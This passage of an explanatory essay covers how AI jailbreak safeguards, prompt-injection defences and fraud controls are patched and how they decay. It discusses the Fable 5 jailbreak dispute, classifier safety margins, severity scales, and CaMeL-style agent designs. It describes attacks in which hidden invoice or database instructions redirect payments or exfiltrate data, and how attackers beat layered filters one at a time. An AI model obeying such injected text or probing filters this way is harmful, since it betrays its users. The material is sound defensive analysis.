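2. The developer reproduces it, running it many times because a model's answers vary and a trick that worked once may rarely work again.
3. The developer judges how severe it is, which determines how urgent the repair is.
4. Engineers retrain the classifier on examples of what it should now block and what it should still allow.
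5. They test the new version on the reported technique and on harmless requests.
6. The developer releases it.
7. Testers and attackers look for variants that still work, and each one they find can start the cycle again.

The cycle can stall at the first step if the person who found the jailbreak has nowhere to report it. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, so its staff have better contacts than most researchers. Even they find that developers dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee they will act.

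Developers can also learn of jailbreaks from one another. *FMF Information Sharing* reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. When the same technique works on several companies' models, this helps the other companies start fixing theirs before an attacker tries it on them.

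Retraining starts with a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier in the summer of 2026, it rewrote the rules, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful research and dual-use research, which can help both attackers and legitimate professionals. The revision took several weeks.

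### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's safeguards. When a classifier blocked a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

Shortly after the release, an independent researcher known for jailbreaking AI models claimed to have got past the safeguards and obtained useful information on several sensitive topics. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

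The US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reported that the controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

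On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their negotiations had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

It came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

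### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic mainly argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

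Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but at least one outside expert also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her. She said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research ...", according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

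The government had some reason for caution. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. Three days after the release, the government knew that someone had got past the safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other officials told the administration that other models could do the same, according to Axios, but only after the company had heard that the controls were coming. The company, the government and Amazon took about two more weeks to check the claim properly.

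That uncertainty could justify a short pause better than a rule based on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to apply the controls as written, any American criminal could still have used the bypass. CAISI, the government's own testing centre, later examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, however, the patch itself prevented very little harm, because an attacker whom the new classifier blocks can take the same request to another model. Fable 5 even forwards blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. The patch may have done more good if the technique could also have unlocked something worse, and it probably made it easier for the government to lift the controls. But it also makes work harder for programmers with harmless requests.

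The dispute over the independent researcher's claim was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic said the method only coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models, and left the separate classifiers working. But training a model to refuse is also a safeguard, and getting past it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if a minor one. Anthropic was using a narrower meaning, which also requires real help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Both sides could therefore have been right about the answers that really came from Fable 5.

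### The safety margin

A classifier cannot perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the developer has to choose which mistakes it would rather make. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories:

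| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block it until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large share as a safety margin |
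| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow it, apart from some false positives |

Suppose programmers send a model a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, so it is worth having only if an average harmful request does at least 1,000 times as much damage as a needless block. That is easy to believe of a request that could help shut down a hospital, but much harder to believe of one that Haiku 4.5 would answer. A needless block does less damage if blocked requests go to a weaker model, since most programmers still get an answer, though a worse one.

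The margin also limits what a jailbreak can do. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches requests that Anthropic blocks only as a precaution, and has to get much further to reach the dangerous ones. Anthropic classes a jailbreak as minor if it reaches only the margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, which makes it less serious than a universal one. On 30 June Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. It expects people to find more, including some harmful ones, because it thinks making any model completely resistant is probably impossible.

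A safeguard that blocks a wide margin of requests around the harmful ones can also block many legitimate ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, including those from people trying to understand their symptoms or a lab result. On 7 August it released a more precise classifier, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least roughly 85% of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

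Those blocks lasted for most of two months, not counting the time when nobody could use the model. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. This defence is reasonable because most people use the model for something other than biology. It also means that a developer can sometimes patch a safeguard by relaxing it, provided the developer has the resources for the research needed to find out which blocks are unnecessary.

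### Grading jailbreaks by severity

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale on which to place Amazon's finding. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had been working with partners in Project Glasswing. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

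| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

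The sum of the four scores determines the provisional level. Assessors can raise that level but cannot lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak had revealed one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if no repair would be possible for a long time. This rule stops a developer from explaining away a high total, although the developer can still choose low scores to begin with.

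Capability gain matters more than the other criteria, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month would have scored well above zero, because in Anthropic's example no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

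The level can also rise over time. A jailbreak known only to a trusted researcher scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score if someone posts it online. A developer therefore needs to regrade a jailbreak when a similar model comes out or the method leaks.

Amazon's technique would probably have scored zero or close to it on this scale, since so many weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had used that argument against the export controls, so its draft unsurprisingly gives capability gain a lot of weight. Capability gain is a sensible measure of what one jailbreak adds, but it does not measure the total danger, which can grow while individual scores fall. Suppose five companies release equally capable models within a month and attackers jailbreak all five. Each company could give its own jailbreak a low score because the other four models provide the same help, although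 attackers would have five ways to get help that nobody could get the month before. The draft would be harder to misuse if it said whether another company's model counts as an existing tool when it gives the same help only after a jailbreak.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's.

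A common scale would still leave developers judging reports about their own products, the problem that Gleave describes, but it could make their judgements easier to challenge. A researcher who disagrees with a grade could name the criterion that the developer scored too low and present evidence. A government could also say in advance which level would lead it to act. Anthropic did something similar for its own response in June, when it said that it would start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. It also said that it was creating a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

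### Blocking one technique or a whole class

In the invented case of the cleaning contractor, extending the callback rule to phone number changes would have blocked one technique, but the fraudsters could have looked for another. The £5,000 limit on new accounts would have reduced the loss from a class of techniques.

A patch for a jailbreak can be narrow or broad. Attackers can evade a classifier that recognises only the wording in a report by changing the wording. Rewording should help them less if the classifier recognises what they want, such as a working exploit. Anthropic trained its June classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had described, so it may catch some variants too. But that behaviour was finding flaws in software, which honest programmers do every day, and this probably explains why the patch blocks more of their requests.

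The figure of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it has the same weakness as the fixed tests that Nasr and colleagues criticised. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in July, after the patch, but left out adaptive attacks. Neither result shows how long an attacker would need to find a variant of Amazon's technique that still works.

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) studies how a developer could block a class of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. A language model writes many variations on a newly discovered jailbreak, and engineers train a classifier on them. After one example of each kind of attack, the best version of this method cut the success rate of further attacks of those kinds by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that differed more from the examples, the factor was more than 15. If the attacks had originally succeeded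 48% of the time, for instance, those factors would bring the rate down to 0.2% and 3.2%.

These results are two years old and come from a prepared collection of jailbreaks, so they cannot show how well the method would work against attackers who study the new classifier. The drop from 240 to 15 suggests that this kind of patch protects less as attacks become less like the examples. Generating variants before attackers do is still a good idea, because part of the cycle's last step then happens before the release.

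How much a developer gains from faster or broader patches depends on how quickly attackers recover. Suppose attackers always return to work after a patch, take F days on average to find a new bypass, and then use it for R days until the developer releases the next patch. The share of the time in which they have a working bypass is

R / (R + F)

With invented numbers:

| Developer's approach | Days to patch (R) | Days to find the next bypass (F) | Time with a working bypass |
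|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, narrow patches | 18 | 14 | 56% |
| Fast, narrow patches | 2 | 14 | 13% |
| Slow, broad patches | 18 | 90 | 17% |
| Fast, broad patches | 2 | 90 | 2% |

In this example, patching nine times as fast helps slightly more than making the next bypass over six times as hard to find. Faster patching may also inconvenience ordinary users less, since a narrow patch should block fewer harmless requests. However, R is measured from when attackers begin using a bypass, not from when somebody reports it. If attackers keep a bypass secret for two months, R will be at least two months, even if the developer can retrain a classifier in two days. Fast patching therefore depends on good monitoring and on giving researchers a reason to report what they find.

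Fast patches also do little against a bypass that needs to work only once. Someone who wants instructions for one attack may have them within an hour, and will still have them after the patch. A patch is more useful against someone copying a model's abilities through thousands of accounts, because they need the bypass to keep working for weeks. Patching it after two days would stop most of the copying.

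### A patch for DNA screening

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI tools for designing proteins created a gap in this check because they can rewrite a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function. A redesigned toxin might therefore go undetected and still be toxic.

*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that screening software could not reliably detect sequences redesigned with openly available tools. The researchers then worked with the software's developers on patches, after which the software caught an average of about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to keep their function. The researchers ran these tests entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the sequences, including the roughly 3%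 that the software still missed, would have produced a working protein.

This patch was meant to cover a whole class of proteins, so the software had to recognise ones that nobody had designed before. The researchers measured success mainly on the sequences that would matter most if someone made them. If they had counted every redesigned sequence equally, the software's score would have risen for catching harmless failed designs and fallen for missing them. Anthropic's capability gain criterion similarly gives little weight to a jailbreak whose results are useless to an attacker.

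The screening patch was harder to release than a patch to Fable 5 because each developer of screening software had to update its own product, and the DNA companies had to use the new versions. The patch offers no protection when a company does not screen its orders.

A DNA company can make repeated attempts to evade screening much harder than an AI developer can. Someone testing a chatbot can reword a blocked request and resend it from a new account in seconds. A DNA customer has to pay and give a delivery address, and the company may ask who they are and what the DNA is for after rejecting an order. Changing a sequence enough to escape detection may also stop the protein from working, and the customer can't find out without making and testing it in a laboratory.

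## Which safeguards lose effectiveness slowly

A failed attempt to evade DNA screening costs money, whereas a failed jailbreak usually costs almost nothing. Making failure expensive is one of six properties that help a safeguard last:

- Attackers cannot copy or relay what it checks. Fraudsters can relay a passcode but not a passkey.
- It needs no fresh human judgement each time. A classifier does not get tired, as people approving an agent's commands do.
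- Failed attempts cost the attacker something. Account bans, for instance, force attackers to keep buying new accounts.
- A success yields little. The £5,000 limit on new accounts would have had this effect in the invented case of the cleaning contractor.
- Someone notices when it fails. In that case, nobody at the company noticed until the real contractor complained.
- Its owner can replace it quickly. A developer can retrain a classifier in days or weeks, but replacing every payment card takes years.

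An attacker's expected profit is pV − c, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the prize and c is the attacker's cost. Proof that is hard to copy and checks that need no judgement both keep p low. Making failed attempts expensive raises c, and keeping prizes small lowers V. Quickly noticing that a safeguard has failed and replacing it can't prevent the first success, but it shortens the time attackers have a working bypass.

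The table compares safeguards on these properties. Entries marked M are based on measurement, and those marked R are based on reasoning about how the safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Hard to copy or relay | No fresh judgement | Failures cost attackers | Success yields little | Failure noticed | Quick to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip in a payment card | Yes (M) | Yes (R) | Partly (R) | Partly (R) | Yes (R) | No (R) |
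| Passkey | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Partly (R) | No (R) |
| One-time passcode | No (M) | No (R) | No (R) | Partly (M) | Yes (R) | No (R) |
| Callback rule | Partly (R) | Partly (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Partly (R) | Yes (R) |
| Phishing training | No (M) | No (M) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (R) |
| Approval of an AI agent's commands | No (R) | No (M) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (R) |
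| Identity check on a model's users | Partly (M) | Partly (R) | Partly (R) | No (R) | Partly (M) | Partly (R) |
| Filter against jailbreaks | Partly (M) | Yes (R) | Partly (R) | Partly (M) | Partly (R) | Yes (M) |
| £5,000 limit on new accounts | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | No (R) | Yes (R) | Partly (R) | Yes (R) |

Only 11 of the 54 entries are based on measurements, and some of those have weak support. For example, the "partly" for the yield of a stolen passcode is based on the fall in the average remote purchase fraud to £132, which could have other causes. Comparing safeguards by their number of yeses would also be misleading. Passkeys have no more yeses than jailbreak filters, but they block relayed logins completely, which matters more than the filters being easy to replace. The £5,000 limit does well partly because it requires no proof that an attacker could fake.

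### Caps, delays and refunds

A cap on payments to a new payee reduces V no matter how the fraudster deceived the victim. A delay saves the money only if someone discovers the fraud before the delay ends. If 30% of victims would realise their mistake within a day, a 24-hour hold can protect them, but it protects the other 70% only if the bank detects the fraud.

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, explains the conditions in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). By the end of the business day after the order, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and an unusual payment is not enough. The bank may use the time only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the receiving bank,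 and must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied. It normally has to tell the payer why it is holding the money.

This power is therefore less automatic than a hold on every new payee. It does nothing about a payment that looks ordinary, and fraudsters already split large sums to make them look ordinary. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* says the extra time will help banks to "break the spell", but victims may not cooperate. ELTA's *Klientas sako „viskas gerai“, bet pinigai keliauja sukčiams*, a Lithuanian article from November 2026, says fraudsters prepare victims for the bank's call and tell them how to explain the payment. A bank can learn more from the receiving bank, which may know that the account is new or that other victims have paid into it.

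A short hold also works better against some scams than others. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims pay within an hour, while a substantial share of scams develop over weeks. A day's wait gives a rushed victim a chance to ask a relative, but it probably won't change the mind of someone who has trusted a fake investment adviser for two months.

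The UK power began only 23 days after the reimbursement rules, so the loss figures can't be used to work out how much it has prevented. The 21% fall in losses reported by Frontier Economics could include the effects of both. The FCA planned to collect data from banks and told them to record how long each delay lasted and whether the payment eventually went through. In the US, PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026) describes a bill that would allow longer holds on suspicious cheques and wire transfers, but the bill is only a proposal and isn't evidence that holds work.

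How much a cap saves depends on how fraudsters collect the money. These averages come from UK Finance's totals for 2025:

| Type of scam | Loss per case | Payments per case | Size of each payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | £28,000 | 1.3 | £22,000 |
| Invoice | £18,000 | 1.6 | £11,000 |
| Investment | £15,000 | 3.8 | £3,900 |
| Romance | £6,200 | 9.7 | £640 |

A limit of £5,000 per payment would block the typical CEO scam but have little effect on the typical romance scam. A limit of £5,000 on the total that a new payee can receive in ninety days is harder to get around, because splitting the money doesn't help. A patient fraudster can still wait out the ninety days or ask the victim to pay a second account.

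The FCA and PSR (the Payment Systems Regulator) reported that victims got back 88% of the money lost to scams covered by the reimbursement rules in the first ten months. Refunds limit fraudsters less than this figure suggests, because when a bank refunds a victim from its own funds, the fraudster keeps the money and V does not change. Freezing the money before the fraudster can withdraw it does reduce V. The FBI's recovery team, for example, secured freezes on 58% of the money it pursued.

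Companies have less of this protection than consumers. In 2025, victims using personal accounts recovered 64% of their losses to authorised push payment fraud, while businesses and other organisations recovered 46%. Victims of CEO fraud recovered only 20%. Larger companies can also agree with their bank that the four-day delay will not apply. A company that does so to keep its payments fast should set its own limits.

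### Restricting what an AI agent can do

A cap works whatever the fraudster tells the clerk, and software can restrict an AI agent in a similar way. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice includes a line telling the agent to pay account C. An ordinary agent reads the request and the invoice together, so it can mistake the fraudster's instruction for the user's. The restriction allows the amount to come from the invoice but requires the recipient to come from the user.

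CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the two apart. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, CaMeL works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program setting out what to do.
2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the invoice and extracts the amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from.
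4. Before each action, that software applies fixed rules, for example that the recipient of a payment must come from the user.

A hidden instruction in the invoice could make the second model output the wrong amount, but it could not add a payment that the program does not contain. More persuasive wording would not change this, because the planning model never reads the invoice.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences of various kinds against attackers who adapt. An AI model had six rounds to improve each attack, learning only how often its attempts worked. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for hidden instructions, the attack success rate on one model rose from 0% to 28%. The rate against CaMeL barely moved, and CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. But on four of the five models, CaMeL also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed more than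 any other defence did. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable, saying that CaMeL keeps task performance comparable.

CaMeL limits an agent most when the user relies on a document to specify what to do. If someone asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page, the planning model can't write a program without reading the list, which a stranger may have edited. CaMeL trades the ability to do some of these tasks for security.

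Several designs from 2026 extend CaMeL or try to reduce its overhead. *CaMeLoT* adds static verification, which means checking a plan before it runs. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets a user name a trusted source, such as an email from Alice. Before the agent takes a sensitive action, ordinary software checks that values such as the recipient come from the user, the user's own protected records or a source the user named. The check relies on the email system's proof of who sent a message, which text inside the message cannot forge. It would not have helped in the cleaning contractor case, because the fraudsters wrote from the supplier's real mailbox.

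In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a gap in CaMeL. They asked a group of agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Each agent used CaMeL, but one included text from a database in its instructions to the next. The second agent treated an instruction hidden in that text as if it came from its user and emailed the data to an outsider. The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels.

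| Design | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% | 0.0% | 24.8 points |
| ROPE, on GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% | 0.3% | 10 points |

The ROPE figures come from different tests, so the table can't show whether ROPE is better than multi-CaMeL. The performance loss from multi-CaMeL fell to about 14 points for the two strongest models, which suggests that better models will make such designs more practical. But the 0.0% attack success rate comes from a fixed set of attacks, and 949 failed attacks per model are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

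CaMeL reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because their planner has to prepare for screens it will never see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks it could do without protection. With a version of CaMeL, it completed 28% of them on the first try and 57% within five tries.

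CaMeL is weaker against false data than against hidden instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks using false data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal rules.

### When layers fail together

Many organisations combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The chance that an attack gets past two layers is

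P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails if the first has failed)

If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time, as in the earlier example of two classifiers. If the second layer fails in half of the cases where the first has failed, both fail together 5% of the time, although each layer's own failure rate is still 10%.

Suppose a company confirms changes of bank details by calling the number on file and emailing the address on file. In 9 of every 100 fraud attempts, the fraudsters have broken into the supplier's mailbox. They can answer the email, and they have already used the mailbox to get the phone number changed, so they beat both checks. In the other 91 attempts, each check fails independently about 1.1% of the time, which is about one attempt. Each check therefore still fails in about 10 attempts out of 100, as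 before, but both fail together in about 9, compared with 1 if all their failures were independent.

Adaptive attackers make these checks less effective over time. Once fraudsters learn that a stolen mailbox gets them past both checks, more of them will start by stealing one. If 50 of the next 100 attempts begin that way, about 50 will succeed, even though the company's checks haven't changed. Adding a third check that also relies on the mailbox would barely help. A £5,000 limit would help, because an attacker can't raise it by controlling the mailbox.

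Foerster and colleagues tested two kinds of check that were meant to back each other up. One compared what the screen-reading model reported with the web page's underlying code, and the other asked a second model to confirm the report. A single attack, which slightly altered the image in an advert, got past both. Making the second model more suspicious also made it flag more harmless pages.

Layers are weaker still if attackers can tell which one stopped them. Suppose each of two filters lets through one version of a request in ten, independently of the other. An attacker who has to beat both and learns nothing from failure needs 100 tries on average. An attacker who knows which filter blocked each try may be able to beat them one at a time, in about 10 tries each, or 20 in total. This is a good reason to use the same refusal message for every filter, although honest users will then find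 it harder to work out what went wrong.

### Choosing between training, a callback and a hold

Suppose a firm receives 40 fake requests a year to change a supplier's bank details. Each request costs the fraudster £500 to make and has a 5% chance of success. If it succeeds, the fraudster takes £30,000 from the firm. The firm expects to lose £60,000 a year (40 × 5% × £30,000), and the fraudster expects a profit of £1,000 per attempt (5% × £30,000 − £500).

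The firm is choosing between more staff training, a callback rule and a 24-hour hold on new payees. During the hold, a manager who did not handle the request reviews it. If a safeguard's effectiveness starts at E₀ and halves with every shelf life s, then after t years it is

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(−t/s)

Adding up the losses prevented over three years gives these results, with invented costs and starting values:

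| Option | Cost a year | Starting effectiveness | Shelf life | Losses prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, repeated every year | £6,000 | 10% | No decline | £18,000 | £0 |
| Callback rule | £4,000 | 80% | 1 year | £61,000 | £49,000 |
| 24-hour hold | £5,000 | 40% | 3 years | £52,000 | £37,000 |
| Callback and hold, failing independently | £9,000 | 88% | – | £93,000 | £66,000 |

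The callback rule is the best single choice here, even though it loses effectiveness three times as fast as the hold. This depends on a guess about the callback rule's shelf life, which the firm can't know in advance. If the shelf life were less than about nine months, the hold would be better.

The table assumes that fraudsters keep making 40 attempts a year. At first, the callback rule cuts their chance of success to 1%, which turns their profit of £1,000 into a loss of £200, and fraudsters who know this will go elsewhere. The attack becomes profitable again once the rule's effectiveness falls below 67%, which takes about three months, or about eight if the hold is also in place. Neither the hold nor the training makes the attack unprofitable on its own.

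Using both the callback rule and the hold looks best, but only if they fail for different reasons. If the manager reviews a new payee by calling the same number as the clerk, the hold will miss many of the same frauds. In the worst case consistent with these numbers, the net benefit of using both falls to £39,000, which is £10,000 less than the callback rule alone. The manager should therefore use a different check, such as asking a colleague who knows the supplier to speak to them in person.

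### Honest customers and less protected victims

Any hold or limit also affects honest people. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments, of which 50 are frauds of £10,000 each, and stops 20 of the frauds. It saves £200,000 and delays 950 honest payments, so the hold is worthwhile if the average delay costs an honest customer less than about £210. Most delays probably cost far less, but a few can cost much more, such as when a buyer misses the deadline for a house purchase. UK banks have to cover interest and charges caused by a delay under the 2024 power, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. A firm can reduce the burden by holding only the first payment to each new payee and telling its suppliers to expect the delay.

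A more serious objection is that fraudsters who meet a limit will look for victims without one. Banks and others told the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refused payment by paying through another bank. Safeguards at a single firm are especially likely to move fraud elsewhere, because customers of other firms are still as profitable to defraud as before.

This is an argument for putting limits at points many frauds need to pass through. If banks restricted how quickly a new account could send money on, they would reduce V for every fraud that used the account, whichever bank the victim used. Fraudsters could still use foreign accounts, and UK losses on international payments have already been rising, but a foreign destination may give the sending bank another reason to check the payment. The least protected people would also benefit, without having to learn or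 remember a procedure.

### What faster searches change

AI shortens the search for a bypass, as the six rounds in *AutoDojo* show. This matters most for safeguards that depend on constant repair. In the earlier example of fast, narrow patches, each patch took 2 days and attackers had a working bypass 13% of the time. If AI cuts the search for each new bypass from 14 days to 1.4, attackers have a working one 59% of the time (2 ÷ 3.4). To get back to 13%, the developer would have to release each patch within about five hours.

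Faster searches help attackers less against a passkey or CaMeL, because no wording makes a browser report the wrong address or lets the planning model read the invoice. Attackers can still use AI to look for routes that these safeguards do not cover, such as the text that one CaMeL agent passed to another. The safeguard's maintainers can run the same search, and closing such a route stops everyone who uses it, whatever their wording.

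AI weakens a cap in a different way, by making attempts cheaper. If the firm in the last example limited each new payee to £5,000, a fraudster with a 5% chance of success would expect £250 from an attempt that cost £500, so would have no reason to try. If AI cut the cost to £50, the expected profit would be £200 per attempt. If fraudsters then made ten times as many attempts, or 400 a year, the firm would lose £100,000 a year, more than the £60,000 it lost before it had a cap. To limit the total, the firm would need one monthly allowance shared by all new payees. An allowance of £5,000 would keep its losses to £60,000 a year however many attempts fraudsters made, but a single honest new supplier could use up the month's allowance.
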